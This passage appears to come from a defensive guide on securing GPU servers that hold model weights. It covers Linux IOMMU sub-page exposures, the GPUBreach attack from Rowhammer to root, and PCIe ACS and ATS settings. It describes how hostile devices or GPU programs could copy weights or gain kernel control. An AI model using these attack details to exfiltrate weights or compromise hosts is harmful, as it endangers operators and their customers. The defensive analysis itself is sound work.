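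The Windows and Linux fixes mainly protect external ports, while nearly all the devices in a GPU server are internal. According to the Thunderclap project's website, *Modern computers are vulnerable to malicious peripheral devices*, hijacked network cards and baseboard management controllers could exploit the same weaknesses.

For a current GPU server, the Linux results matter most. The table on Fedora's pages may have moved since, but the underlying limit hasn't changed. *CAPIO* (2025) still describes IOMMU protection as working in pages, typically of 4 KB, and *DMAAUTH* (2024) listed sub-page attacks as a remaining threat with the IOMMU on. Separating the main function pointers had not made Linux's packet buffers safe, so Markettos and colleagues were too optimistic on that point.

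### Four kinds of exposure in Linux

Markuze and colleagues showed this in 2021. They divided sub-page exposures into four types:

| What shares the page with the buffer | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's own data | The driver put the buffer inside a larger structure | A function pointer in the driver for NVMe storage over Fibre Channel |
| The kernel's bookkeeping | A kernel subsystem stores its records beside the buffer | The record kept with each packet |
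| Another mapped buffer | The allocator cuts several buffers from one page | The two packet buffers above |
| Unrelated kernel data | Chance | The network address table on Fedora |

Driver developers can usually fix the first type themselves. The others come from how the kernel allocates memory, so even a carefully written driver can have them.

To find out how common these exposures were, Markuze and colleagues wrote a program that searched the Linux 5.0 source code. It examined 1,019 driver calls that map a buffer and flagged 742 of them (72.8%). The paper's abstract gives the 72.8% as a share of drivers, but the detailed results count mapping calls. In 464 calls, the packet record was on the mapped page; in 156, the driver exposed function pointers through its own structures; and 344 involved buffers that could share a page. Some calls had more than one problem.

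These figures count opportunities for attack rather than working attacks. To run code in the kernel, the attacker also needs the kernel's address for a buffer that the device has filled, and enough time to change the function pointer before the kernel uses it.

Markuze and colleagues met all these conditions on a 28-core Dell PowerEdge R730 server running Linux 5.0. In place of a hostile card, they used a FireWire device that shared the network card's mappings. They were able to find a buffer's address because a server starts in much the same way each time. Across 256 restarts with mlx5_core, the driver that gpu-07 uses for its DPU and network card, many of the driver's buffers landed on the same physical pages more than half the time, and more than 95% of the time on Linux 4.15. As with the attack during boot, a fleet of identical servers makes this easier.

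Another of their attacks is a greater threat to model weights. If a server forwards packets between networks, a hostile card can alter a received packet's record so that it lists other pages of memory as part of the packet. When the server forwards the packet, the driver maps those pages for the card to read. The card could read any page this way, including weights in the page cache. Forwarding is normally off on Linux servers, but it is often on for hosts that run containers.

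### From GPU memory to control of the host

A GPU also shares memory with its driver, and a hostile GPU can exploit the driver's trust in the contents of that memory. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto began their attack from an ordinary user's program on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. ECC was off and the IOMMU was on.

The program first used Rowhammer to gain control of the GPU's page tables, much as GDDRHammer and GeForge do. Hammering six banks produced 34 bit flips, nine of them usable, and finding each usable flip took about three hours. Once the program had a usable flip, it took control of GPU memory in less than 20 seconds.

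The program could read memory belonging to other users of the same GPU. Lin and colleagues used it to copy the weights of language models with seven or eight billion parameters from a running server. Each copy was about 16 GB and took about a minute and a half. At that rate, copying all 48 GB of the card's memory would take about four and a half minutes.

The attack on the host used a message queue in host memory. A small processor on the GPU writes messages there for the driver, so the IOMMU must allow the GPU to write to it. The takeover worked as follows:

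1. The program used its control of the GPU to overwrite a message in the queue, including the field that gives the message's length.
2. The driver began copying the message into a buffer in kernel memory that the GPU couldn't reach. The buffer had room for 16 queue entries, but the driver didn't check the length against that limit.
3. The copy ran past the end of the buffer and overwrote pointers that the driver used later.
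4. The driver followed a false pointer and wrote to a kernel address of the attacker's choice. The attacker used this write to gain root privileges.

The attacker also needs to know some kernel addresses, which Lin and colleagues assumed known side-channel attacks would reveal. They ran the full attack with driver version 580.95.05 and found that the part targeting the driver worked on versions from 545.23.08 onwards. It also worked on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4, although they had to simulate the bit flips on those cards.

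The driver flaw doesn't depend on Rowhammer, so an attacker who controlled the GPU in some other way, such as through its firmware, might also exploit it. GPUBreach is therefore relevant to operators of HBM cards, even though nobody has demonstrated its first stage on their hardware.

Lin and colleagues read the driver's code and found dozens of places, including the message queue, where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. Some of the code had checks, but only in debugging builds, so the version that customers install lacked them.

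Lin and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer security notice. In August 2026 NVIDIA advised using ECC and the IOMMU together, which makes the attack harder but doesn't correct the driver. Operators should ask NVIDIA which driver release checks the length of these messages and whether it also fixes the other unchecked values. They can't assume that a release does either just because it is newer than 580.95.05.

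### Whether GPUBreach defeats the IOMMU

The IOMMU worked correctly during the attack and kept the GPU within the pages that the kernel had mapped for it. The driver made the damaging write, and the driver runs on the processor, whose memory accesses don't go through the IOMMU. The paper's abstract describes the attack as "defeating the protections provided by the IOMMU", which is fair as a description of the result, since an ordinary user gained root with the IOMMU on.

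The remedy is therefore a bounds check in the driver. Strict mode wouldn't have prevented the attack, and neither would a more precise IOMMU, because the GPU needs write access to the message queue. Operators also can't rely on the IOMMU's log to detect the attack, because there are no blocked requests to report if the GPU stays within its permitted pages.

The IOMMU still helps against GPUBreach. With it on, the attacker must find a flaw in the driver, which the vendor can fix with an update.

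### Copying through bounce buffers

Linux can prevent sub-page exposure by using bounce buffers. When a driver maps a buffer that doesn't fill whole pages, the kernel gives the device the address of a separate buffer on pages with no unrelated data. *SEVerity* (2021) describes how the kernel copies the contents to the driver's own buffer after the device writes to the bounce buffer. For the packet in the example, the kernel would copy 1,500 bytes, and the DPU would have no access to page 0x5c3a2.

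Rajapaksha and colleagues found little extra loss of throughput in their tests. But Linux reserves this protection for untrusted devices, so none of the devices in gpu-07 would get it by default.

Bounce buffers also suit only single transfers. A ring or a GPU's message queue has to stay accessible to both the device and the driver, so the kernel can't replace it with a temporary copy. Bounce buffers would therefore not have stopped GPUBreach. They don't suit RDMA either, because the network card needs continuing access to the registered memory.

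Copying also doesn't make the data trustworthy. *SEVerity* attacked a virtual machine with encrypted memory, which copies device data in the same way. The attack injected data through the machine's normal input, then ran it as code by exploiting the lack of memory integrity protection in AMD's older SEV-ES.

### Keeping shared data on separate pages

The kernel can also avoid sub-page exposure by putting device buffers on pages that hold nothing else. For packet buffers, this takes little extra memory. Markuze and colleagues report that mlx5_core on Linux 5.0 used 64 MB per port with 2 KB buffers. Giving each buffer a full 4 KB page would double that to 128 MB, which is negligible on a server with 2 TB of memory.

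But each packet would still share its page with its own record. Moving the record elsewhere means changing network code that many drivers use. Markettos and colleagues warn that separating data more thoroughly also requires more IOMMU mappings, which take up limited space in the IOTLB. A separate allocator isn't enough, because drivers can call a standard kernel function that puts a new record in the device's buffer.

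Apple's fix shows the risk of leaving function pointers where a device can reach them. Apple combined the pointers with a secret value so that a device couldn't easily replace them. Markuze and colleagues later pointed out that the original pointer had only two possible values. An attacker who learns where the kernel is in memory can therefore work out the secret from the scrambled pointer.

### Checking what the device writes

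Separate pages don't help when the driver has to use the device's data. The driver must treat every value the device can write as potentially hostile and check a private copy of it.

Checking a value in shared memory isn't safe, because the device can change it after the check. For example, a driver might read a length of 12, confirm that it is within a limit of 16, and then read the length again as 40 when it starts copying. The driver should copy the length once into memory that the device can't reach, check the copy, and use only the copy from then on. In GPUBreach, the driver copied the message to private memory, but it used an unchecked length to decide how much to copy.

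Drivers should also avoid reading back their own data from shared memory. A driver may store a pointer there during start-up and use it hours later, assuming the device has not changed it. *VIA* (2021) found pointers exposed this way in the drivers for VMware's vmxnet3 and Google's GVE virtual network cards and for Intel's older e100 cards. By replacing the pointer, a hostile device could make the vmxnet3 driver call a function of the device's choice. The driver can prevent this by keeping the pointer in private memory and giving the device only a number that identifies it. When the device returns the number, the driver checks that it is in range.

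These checks should cost little compared with copying whole buffers. The difficulty is finding every place that needs one.

### Searching drivers automatically

*Dynamic Detection of Vulnerable DMA Race Conditions* (Johannesmeyer, Isemann and colleagues, 2025) presents DMARacer, a tool for finding unsafe uses of shared memory while the kernel is running. DMARacer records when drivers map memory, monitors how the kernel uses that memory, and follows values that a device could have changed. It reports a vulnerable operation if, for example, such a value later controls where the kernel writes.

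In Linux 6.5.8, DMARacer found 817 improper memory accesses and 344 vulnerable operations. The count of improper accesses overstates the security problem, because in 576 of them the kernel used a buffer while the device was supposed to have it, which mainly causes reliability problems. Of those 576, 455 were in vmxnet3. The other 241 accesses involved memory that the device could change at any time. The vulnerable operations are more serious, because 312 of them were writes to addresses that a device could influence. Johannesmeyer and colleagues checked 56 of the 344 operations by hand and found that 9% of those were false alarms.

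Of the vulnerable operations, 99% depended on data that the kernel had written itself and later trusted. For example, the DMA pool, a kernel service that gives drivers small pieces of shared memory, kept its list of free pieces inside that memory. By changing a link in the list, a device could make the kernel hand out an address elsewhere in kernel memory as if it were free. The driver would then overwrite whatever was there. Johannesmeyer and colleagues consider every driver that uses the pool potentially vulnerable.

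Even the bounce buffer code was exposed. Some network drivers stored a buffer's address in shared memory and passed it back to the kernel when they unmapped the buffer. If the device had changed the address, a check in the bounce buffer code could fail and crash the kernel.

These flaws come from the design of the drivers and the kernel, so better IOMMU hardware wouldn't remove them. Johannesmeyer and colleagues assumed an ideal IOMMU that could protect individual bytes, so their results don't include sub-page exposure. When they reported the problems, the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman replied, "We trust the hardware pretty implicitly."

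DMARacer can't certify the drivers in a GPU server, because it finds problems only in code that runs during the test. Johannesmeyer and colleagues used 147 devices that QEMU can emulate, and their tests reached only 68 of the 1,631 places where Linux maps memory for devices. The emulated devices did not include NVIDIA's GPUs or ConnectX cards, so the results don't show how safe the drivers for that hardware are. A vendor could run DMARacer with the real hardware, and a buyer could reasonably ask for the results. The tool made the kernel about five times slower in benchmarks, so it is suitable for a test laboratory but not for a production server.

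### What an operator can do

Most of these repairs are up to kernel developers and hardware vendors, but operators can reduce what a hostile device can exploit:

- **Remove unneeded drivers.** The devices listed for gpu-07 use four: nvme, nvidia, mlx5_core and ast. Blocking network drivers for hardware that isn't installed prevents a hijacked card from posing as another model to get a weaker driver.
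- **Turn packet forwarding off** unless the server needs it. If containers depend on forwarding, the network cards' firmware deserves closer checks.
- **Don't let users who distrust each other share a GPU** by taking turns or running programs side by side. GPUBreach can read another user's weights without attacking the host.
- **Consider assigning the GPU to a virtual machine.** A flaw in the GPU driver then gives the attacker control of that machine's kernel instead of the host's. This helps protect other customers, but not weights inside the same virtual machine.

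Some attacks leave traces outside the IOMMU's log. If a card holds on to a buffer by never reporting that it has sent a packet, the driver usually times out after a few seconds and resets the card. Repeated transmit timeouts on one card are worth investigating, although faulty hardware and ordinary bugs are more likely causes than an attack. A card that reports a different model number after a restart is much more suspicious.

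GPUBreach corrupts the message queue, so the GPU needs a reset. On a cluster where users run their own programs, an unexplained driver crash followed by a GPU reset may mean someone already has root. The operator should keep model weights off that server until someone has examined it, and reinstall the host from a trusted image if the cause remains unclear.

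## Controlling direct traffic between GPUs and network cards

A network card can read and write the memory of a GPU behind the same PCIe switch without any request reaching the IOMMU. GPUDirect RDMA depends on this peer-to-peer DMA for its speed. Access Control Services (ACS), a group of settings on PCIe ports, can force such traffic up to the root complex, where the IOMMU can check it, but this route can be very slow. In *ATS vs IOMMU-regroup*, Yan (2024) measured about 390 Gb/s with ACS off and 85 Gb/s with it on, using servers with H100 GPUs and 400 Gb/s cards.

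Operators may run into this loss just by turning on the IOMMU. Gunthorpe (2026) explains in *Disable ACS SV capability for the broken IDT switches* that Linux turns on ACS protection at boot whenever an IOMMU driver is present, even on a server with no virtual machines. GPU vendors then usually advise turning ACS off again.

### One transfer by two routes

NVIDIA's *Appendix* on ATS and ACS settings describes a server with eight H200 GPUs, each sharing a switch with one network card. Behind the first switch are an NVMe drive at 18:00.0, a GPU at 19:00.0 and a ConnectX-7 card at 1a:00.0. Suppose the GPU's memory window starts at 0x40000000000, and a program sends a buffer that starts 2 GiB into it, at 0x40080000000.

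With ACS off, the transfer goes like this:

1. The program registers the buffer. A kernel module called nvidia-peermem, or the newer DMA-BUF feature of Linux, lets the card's driver find the buffer's place in the window. The driver writes 0x40080000000 into the card's address table.
2. The card sends a read request for that address.
3. The switch finds that the address belongs to the GPU and passes the request straight down to it.
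4. The GPU replies with the data, and the switch delivers the reply to 1a:00.0.

With ACS redirection on and the IOMMU translating, the same transfer takes a longer route:

1. At registration, the kernel also maps the buffer for the card, say at IOVA 0xbf400000.
2. The card sends a read request for 0xbf400000. The switch port above the card sends it up to the root complex.
3. The IOMMU looks up the address in the tables for 1a:00.0, checks permission and replaces it with 0x40080000000.
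4. The root complex sends the request back down to the switch, which delivers it to the GPU.
5. The GPU's reply also goes up to the root complex and back down.

### What a hostile card could read

The size of the GPU's BAR limits how much of its memory other PCIe devices can reach at one time. A BAR's size must be a power of two, so an H100 with 80 GB needs a 128 GB BAR to expose all its memory. NVIDIA's large data-centre GPUs have BARs big enough to do this, while many desktop cards expose only 256 MB at a time by default. The command `nvidia-smi -q` shows the BAR's size under "BAR1 Memory Usage".

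The driver controls what the window exposes, because incoming addresses also go through the GPU's page tables. It can limit the mapping to buffers that programs register, but NVIDIA's open-source driver also has a mode that permanently maps all GPU memory. A second window leads to the GPU's control registers, and a hostile card that can write there may be able to change what the first window exposes. A defender should therefore assume that a card with direct access can read all of the GPU's memory. Copying 80 GB at 390 Gb/s takes about 1.6 seconds.

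| ACS redirection | IOMMU | GPU memory the card can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Any setting | Everything the window exposes |
| On | Off or in passthrough mode | Usually the same, at lower speed |
| On | Translating, with the host using the card | Buffers mapped for the card |
| On | Translating, with the card and GPU in one virtual machine | Everything that GPU's window exposes |

The second row shows an easy mistake, which is to turn on ACS but leave the IOMMU in passthrough mode. Redirection only sends requests to the IOMMU, so this setup slows transfers and provides almost no protection. The lower speed doesn't help much either, since copying the same 80 GB at 85 Gb/s takes only 7.5 seconds.

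The last row follows from how hypervisors assign devices. Lu and colleagues explain that VFIO maps the devices' address windows into the container's address space and configures the IOMMU to match. ACS then protects other customers' GPUs from the network card, but not the GPU in the same virtual machine as the card.

With ACS off and the IOMMU translating, a network card can bypass the IOMMU's check only for devices behind its own switch. On the H200 server, that is one GPU, which may hold an eighth of a model. But all eight network cards run the same firmware, so an attacker who can take over one can probably take over the rest and reach every GPU.

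### The ACS controls

ACS has seven basic controls, which an operator can set separately on each switch port and root port. The third column gives NVIDIA's settings for virtual machines that use ATS, which lets the card request address translations and cache them.

| Control, as `lspci` names it | What the port does when it is on | NVIDIA's setting with ATS |
|---|---|---|
| Source validation (`SrcValid`) | Rejects requests whose requester ID has a bus number from outside the port's branch | On |
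| Translation blocking (`TransBlk`) | Rejects requests marked as already translated | Off |
| Request redirect (`ReqRedir`) | Sends requests for other devices up to the root complex | On |
| Completion redirect (`CmpltRedir`) | Sends replies to other devices up to the root complex | On |
| Upstream forwarding (`UpstreamFwd`) | Sends up requests that would otherwise go back out through the same port | On |
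| Egress control (`EgressCtrl`) | Restricts traffic between chosen ports | Off |
| Direct translated peer-to-peer (`DirectTrans`) | Lets already translated requests go straight to another device, despite request redirect | On |

Source validation stops a card from using a requester ID from another branch to gain the IOMMU permissions assigned to that ID. It checks only the bus number, so the DPU port at 53:00.0 could still use 53:00.1 as its requester ID.

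The settings on the port above the network card matter most. Gunthorpe (2025), in *Fix incorrect iommu_groups with PCIe ACS*, points out that ACS restricts only where a device's own requests may go, not which requests it can receive from other devices. If the port above the GPU has every ACS control enabled and the port above the card has none, the card can still send read and write requests straight to the GPU. The GPU's replies to reads would be redirected, but the card would still get the data.

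### How ACS determines the groups

Linux uses ACS to decide which devices it can treat as isolated. Gunthorpe's grouping patches treat a port as isolating only if source validation, request redirect, completion redirect and upstream forwarding are all on. A device can have its own group if every port on its path to the root complex isolates. The drive, the GPU and the card at 1a:00.0 should all share one group if the port above the card doesn't isolate.

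Gunthorpe, who works at NVIDIA, found that in September 2025 Linux put each device behind a switch in a separate IOMMU group even when ACS was off on all the ports above them. A host could then assign the network card to one customer and the GPU to another while the direct path between them stayed open. Gunthorpe called this "a serious failure for the VFIO security model", and suggested in the patch notes that nobody had noticed because few people use the kernel options that turn ACS off.

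Direct translated peer-to-peer isn't one of the four required controls, so a network card and a GPU can appear in separate IOMMU groups even when the switch passes translated requests directly between them.

Operators can change ACS in several ways, and the group listing doesn't always reflect the result:

| Option | Effect on the switch | Effect on the groups |
|---|---|---|
| `pci=disable_acs_redir=` | Turns off request redirect, completion redirect and egress control on the named ports | Should merge the affected devices, but doesn't without Gunthorpe's fix |
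| `pci=config_acs=` | Sets individual controls on the named ports | Should follow the new settings, with the same exception |
| `pcie_acs_override=` | None | Splits groups as if the hardware isolated the devices |
| A `setpci` script after boot | Writes new values straight to the ports | None, because Linux has already formed the groups |

`pcie_acs_override` is the most misleading of these. It comes from a patch outside the standard kernel, and people use it to assign devices separately when the hardware can't isolate them. This makes it unsuitable for a server that holds other people's model weights.

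An operator should therefore read the ACS settings of each switch port as well as the IOMMU groups. On the port above the card, `ReqRedir+` in the `ACSCtl` line of `lspci -vvv` means request redirect is on, and `ReqRedir-` means it is off. The `ACSCap` line above it shows only what the port supports. In NVIDIA's example, a port on a Broadcom PEX890xx switch supports every control except egress control, but all of them are off.

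### Kernel changes in 2025 and 2026

Gunthorpe's patches put everything below the first non-isolating part of the path into one group. This closes the gap but can stop existing virtual machines from starting, because a group can have only one owner. Gunthorpe therefore recommended that anyone adding the fix to an older kernel also include `config_acs`, so operators can turn ACS back on only where they need it.

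A separate mistake in 2026 made some groups too large. A change to the timing of ACS reached older stable kernels, where Linux formed its groups before turning ACS on. Sadhasivam's *Revert "PCI: Enable ACS after configuring IOMMU for OF platforms"* (2026), which withdrew the change, reports that it merged devices that should have been separate on some AMD machines. An April 2026 regression report on the Linux kernel mailing list describes a virtual machine that would not start because its storage controller was in the same group as another device. Operators notice this kind of failure, whereas groups that are too small expose data without any error message.

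Newer switches may also support ACS Enhanced, a PCIe 5.0 extension that controls traffic the original ACS controls don't cover. Gunthorpe warned that Linux was leaving the new controls at zero, which could break isolation on hardware that supports them, even with request redirect on. Wang's *Add support for ACS Enhanced Capability* (2026) turns them on by default and takes them into account when Linux forms groups. The patch series had reached its eighth version by late May 2026, but Helgaas's *PCI changes for v7.2* (2026), from June, doesn't list it. Buyers of new servers should ask whether the switches support ACS Enhanced and which kernel version sets it correctly.

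Hardware can also advertise features that don't work. In July 2026, Linux's PCI maintainers accepted Harvey's *Add ACS quirk for Pericom PI7C9X2G608 switches* (2026), a workaround for a small, older switch whose request redirect doesn't work.

### What redirection costs

Yan tested two types of server with a standard RDMA benchmark that writes from GPU memory. The table gives the results for the first type. A NUMA node is a processor, or part of one, with the memory and devices attached to it.

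| Route between card and GPU | Bare metal | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Same switch, ACS on | 85 Gb/s | 85 Gb/s |
| Same switch, ACS off | 390 Gb/s | 85 Gb/s |
| Same switch, ATS on | 390 Gb/s | 390 Gb/s |
| Another switch, same NUMA node | 255 Gb/s | 255 Gb/s |
| Another switch, different NUMA node | 250 Gb/s | 250 Gb/s |

On bare metal, ACS cut throughput by 78%. In the virtual machine, turning ACS off made no difference, probably because the card sends the guest's address for the GPU, which doesn't match the GPU's physical address range. The switch therefore sends the request upstream for translation whether ACS is on or off. ATS gives the card the physical address in advance, and with direct translated peer-to-peer on, the switch can then send the request directly to the GPU.

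Address translation, which Yan blames for the bottleneck, can't fully explain it. In the virtual machine, traffic to a GPU behind another switch also needs translation, yet it ran about three times as fast as traffic to a GPU behind the network card's own switch. The link between switch and processor carries roughly 500 Gb/s in each direction, so its bandwidth doesn't explain the 85 Gb/s result either. Sending a request back down the link it came up on seems to be especially slow on this hardware.

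The second server type reached only 120 Gb/s on bare metal with ACS off, though its results between switches were the same as the first type's. Turning ACS off on this second type raised throughput by 35 Gb/s but removed the IOMMU's check. Yan's abstract mentions problems with switch and network card firmware, which may explain the low speed. An operator should measure throughput on the actual server with ACS on and off before concluding that ACS is causing a slow transfer.

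### What NVIDIA advises

NCCL is NVIDIA's library for exchanging data among GPUs, and most training software for NVIDIA GPUs uses it. The library's documentation, *GPU troubleshooting*, says that on bare metal, ACS on PCIe switches "needs to be disabled", and warns that redirected traffic can cause poor performance or even a hang. For virtual machines, it says that "disabling ACS is not an option" and recommends ATS for full speed. AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* gives much the same advice for AMD GPUs.

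The bare-metal instructions make sense for speed but remove more protection than necessary. NVIDIA's script clears all ACS controls on every PCIe device in the server that has them, including those that isolate drives and other devices not involved in GPUDirect. The page also suggests disabling VT-d in the firmware on some systems, which would expose all of host memory.

Both vendors' pages tell operators to look for `SrcValid+` as a sign that ACS is on. This is a reasonable first test for someone trying to turn ACS off, but it isn't enough for a security check. A port could show `SrcValid+` and `ReqRedir-`, which means it validates the card's requester ID but still lets the card's requests go directly to the GPU.

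For virtual machines, NVIDIA's settings use the value 0x5D for the control register. The operator must apply them on the host after every restart, because the ports don't keep them. ATS is off by default on NVIDIA's network cards, and turning it on requires restarting the host, not just the virtual machine.

### Choosing between the three arrangements

| Arrangement | Speed in Yan's first server | What the operator must trust |
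|---|---|---|
| ACS off | 390 Gb/s on bare metal, 85 in a virtual machine | Every device behind the switch |
| ACS on, no ATS | 85 Gb/s | The switch and the IOMMU's settings |
| ACS on, with ATS | 390 Gb/s | The switch, the IOMMU's settings and the card's honesty about translated addresses |

Disabling ACS suits a single-tenant training cluster whose operator controls the firmware and runs only its own jobs. The operator should treat all devices behind a PCIe switch as one unit and assume that an attacker who takes over a network card can also reach the model weights on the GPUs behind that switch.

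Even then, most ports can keep their protection. To let the card read the GPU directly, the operator needs to turn off request redirect on the port above the card and completion redirect on the port above the GPU. On the H200 server, the port above the NVMe drive can keep all its controls on, so that a drive with hostile firmware can't copy the GPU's memory into its own storage. The operator can make these settings at boot with `config_acs`. Wang's patches add a documented example for several ports and a recommendation to put the value in quotation marks, because the boot loader can misinterpret the semicolons between entries.

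Turning ACS off helps only if the card has the GPU's real address. If the driver gives it an IOVA instead, the switch finds no match and sends the request upstream, just as in a virtual machine. Throughput that stays near 85 Gb/s with ACS off may indicate this. Putting the IOMMU in passthrough mode would fix the speed, but it would also give the card access to all of host memory. ATS is better to try first, since Yan reached 390 Gb/s with it on bare metal as well.

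**Turning ACS on without ATS suits a server that uses its network lightly.** At 85 Gb/s, loading a 140 GB model takes about 13 seconds instead of three, which hardly matters if the server then runs for weeks. Training can sometimes tolerate a slower network too. *Vela* (Mohan, Walkup and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM training system on which an 11-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary TCP at about 92% of its GPUDirect speed with a batch size of 32. With a batch size of one, only GPUDirect gave good results.

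Pairing each network card with a GPU behind a different switch might recover some of the lost speed, because that traffic passes through the root complex anyway and reached about 250 Gb/s in Yan's tests. Yan's results don't show whether eight pairs could sustain that speed simultaneously.

**Enabling ACS with ATS suits a shared cloud server.** Without ACS, one customer's card might reach another customer's GPU behind the same switch, and Yan's results suggest that disabling ACS wouldn't make virtual machines faster. Alibaba and IBM have used ACS with ATS in production. In tests on 32 GPUs, Mohan and colleagues found that training in virtual machines ran within about 5% of bare-metal speed after they adjusted the firmware, the network card, the hypervisor, the virtual machine's definition and the guest.

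Even with ATS, throughput can still fall when the card's translation cache is too small. In a deliberately unfavourable test with 4 KB pages, Lu and colleagues measured a drop on a 200 Gb/s card from 190 Gb/s to 170 Gb/s for messages over 2 MB, and to about 150 Gb/s for messages over 32 MB. They also found that a switch limit on one server model allowed only 32 virtual network devices to use GPUDirect, while some of Alibaba's servers run more than 100 containers.

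With ATS, the switch relies on the card to mark its requests correctly, so a hostile card could mark any address as already translated and reach the GPU as if ACS were off. A provider that uses ATS must therefore prevent customers from changing the card's firmware, and verify that firmware before another customer uses the server.

In the B300 generation, this trust extends to ACS, because the switch that enforces it is inside the ConnectX-8 card. If the firmware that an attacker would take over also controls the switch, the port settings may offer little protection. Buyers should ask NVIDIA whether the switch is controlled separately from that firmware, and whether the card can change its own ACS settings after the host has set them.

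## Deciding which devices may translate addresses themselves

Address Translation Services (ATS) let a PCIe device request a physical address from the IOMMU, cache it and use it directly from then on. Yan found that this can restore the full speed of GPUDirect in a virtual machine. However, it weakens enforcement, because the IOMMU normally doesn't check which pages the device reads and writes using translated addresses. An operator should therefore grant ATS only to devices that need the speed and whose firmware the operator has good reason to trust.

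### The exchange between device and IOMMU

Every PCIe memory request has a two-bit address type field, which the sender fills in. The IOMMU treats the request accordingly:

| Address type | What the device sends | What the IOMMU does |
|---|---|---|
| Untranslated | An IOVA, with a read or write | Looks up the address and checks permission |
| Translation request | An IOVA, with no data | Looks up the address and sends back the result |
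| Translated | A physical address, with a read or write | Normally checks only that the device may use ATS |

Take the DPU at 53:00.0 again, with its packet buffer mapped at IOVA 0xffe45000. With ATS on, a transfer goes like this:

1. The DPU sends a translation request for 0xffe45000.
2. The IOMMU walks the DPU's page tables and replies with physical address 0x5c3a2000 and the permission, here write only. If the kernel had mapped nothing there, the reply would grant no access.
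3. The DPU stores the answer in its own address translation cache.
4. When the packet arrives, the DPU sends a write to 0x5c3a2000 and marks it as translated. The IOMMU lets it through without consulting the page tables.
5. When the kernel unmaps the buffer, it deletes the page-table entry and purges the IOTLB. It then has the IOMMU send the DPU an invalidation message. The DPU must drop its copy, finish any transfers that still use it, and confirm.

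The last step has to clear the IOTLB entry before the DPU's copy, because otherwise the DPU could request the translation again and receive the old one from the IOTLB.

With ATS, the DPU itself, rather than the IOMMU, has to enforce both the write-only permission and its removal. A hostile DPU that marks its own addresses as already translated can reach host memory as well as GPUs. It could copy all 2 TB of host memory over a 63 GB/s link in about 32 seconds.

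ATS is still safer than passthrough when the device follows the protocol. If a faulty driver gives the card a wrong address, the card requests a translation and the IOMMU rejects it. In passthrough mode, the card's access would go straight to memory.

### A card that only had to claim support

Markettos and colleagues demonstrated the bypass on Linux with their FPGA network card. At first the card didn't advertise ATS, and it couldn't reach any memory. When they made it advertise ATS, Linux enabled ATS on the card and in the PCIe switches. The card then marked its requests as translated and had unrestricted access to memory, although the IOMMU was on throughout.

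ACS translation blocking could have stopped these requests, but Linux left it off by default. Only two of the team's nine test machines, the Xeon server and a Dell laptop, supported ATS. FreeBSD and macOS didn't support it, so they weren't vulnerable to this attack.

The concern for a GPU server is that the card itself advertises support for Address Translation Services (ATS). NVIDIA leaves ATS off by default, but this offers little protection because the card stores the setting. Hostile firmware could advertise ATS at the next restart, and Linux would normally turn it on if the platform supports it.

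An FPGA can produce any packet its user wants. On a commercial card, fixed circuits may fill in the address type field, in which case hijacked firmware might not be able to forge it. Buyers should ask the vendor whether firmware can send a translated request for an address that the IOMMU never supplied.

### Which devices Linux marks as untrusted

The Linux 5.0 change that turned on the IOMMU for Thunderbolt ports also disabled ATS there. Linux now does not enable ATS for any device it marks as untrusted, and it turns on translation blocking at the ports above such devices if the hardware supports it.

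The mark depends on where a device is connected, not on its maker, model or firmware version. Linux applies it to devices below a port that the system firmware describes as external-facing, and everything further down the same branch inherits it.

The devices in gpu-07 and the cards in a DGX B300 are internal, so Linux would not normally mark any of them as untrusted. Even an expansion chassis connected by a PCIe cable would count as trusted unless the firmware labelled its port as external-facing. Linux has no simple boot option for marking one internal card as untrusted, so operators have to refuse ATS by other means.

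### Checks the host can still make

| Check | Where it happens | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| ATS permission for each device | The IOMMU | Translated requests that a switch delivers directly to another device |
| Translation blocking | The port above the device | Anything, if the attacker also controls the port |
| Second check of translated addresses | The IOMMU, if the hardware supports it | Requests that never reach the IOMMU |

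Intel, AMD and Arm all store this permission as a field in the IOMMU's entry for each device. When the permission is off, the IOMMU rejects both the device's translation requests and its requests marked as already translated. Arm calls the field EATS, and Chen's *iommu/arm-smmu-v3* proposed clearing it automatically when a device stops responding to invalidations.

A PCIe switch does not check whether a device has ATS permission. If the ACS control for direct translated peer-to-peer is on, the switch forwards requests marked as translated directly between the devices below it, so a card without ATS permission could still reach a GPU below the same switch. An operator who turns ATS off should therefore turn off this control too.

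Translation blocking closes both routes because the port rejects marked requests instead of forwarding them. It suits a device that never needs ATS, but if the device does use ATS, blocking makes its transfers fail.

An optional feature in Arm's specification would let the operator keep ATS without trusting the card completely. The card receives only a guest physical address, and the IOMMU translates that address again, using the hypervisor's tables, each time the card uses it. A hostile card could then reach only its own virtual machine's memory. This doesn't help GPUDirect much, because requests with guest addresses still have to take the detour through the IOMMU that ATS was meant to avoid.

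Arm also defines an optional table of the physical pages that each device may reach with translated requests. Operators shouldn't assume that a particular server chip has either feature, or that their kernel uses it. On Intel and AMD servers, they should plan on having only the per-device permission unless the vendor documents something stronger. AMD customers who use SEV-SNP should ask whether the page-ownership check covers translated requests.

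### What ATS cost Alibaba

Alibaba Cloud's secure containers show why a provider might accept the risk. They used virtual functions, separate PCIe devices that one network card presents to different customers. A container's driver has only guest physical addresses, so the card got the GPU's real address from the IOMMU through ATS, as Lu and colleagues explain.

Lu and colleagues measured 393 Gb/s for their new system, Stellar, and 141 Gb/s for HyV and MasQ, two older designs that sent this traffic through the root complex.

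One of several problems with the old arrangement was the limit of 32 GPUDirect devices on one server model, which arose because the table in each PCIe switch had room for only 32 requester IDs. That server had four switches and four network cards, and Lu and colleagues report a limit of eight virtual functions per card. This limit would follow if every function needs an entry in every switch, since 32 entries shared equally among four cards allow eight functions per card.

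On one server model, ATS also wouldn't work while the host kernel had the IOMMU in passthrough mode. Alibaba chose translation with ATS, which kept GPUDirect fast but slowed the host's TCP traffic, because the kernel had to use IOVAs for it. Lu and colleagues suspected the processor or the kernel settings but didn't find the cause. On Intel servers, one possible cause is the older format of the IOMMU's tables, in which one field per device selects either passthrough or translation with ATS.

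This conflict matters less for a server that holds model weights than it did for Alibaba. Translation is the safer setting for the host anyway, and the TCP slowdown normally comes with it.

The card's translation cache was also too small for large transfers. In Lu and colleagues' experience, such a cache holds translations for tens of thousands of pages. With 4 KB pages, 30,000 translations cover

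30,000 × 4,096 bytes ≈ 123 MB,

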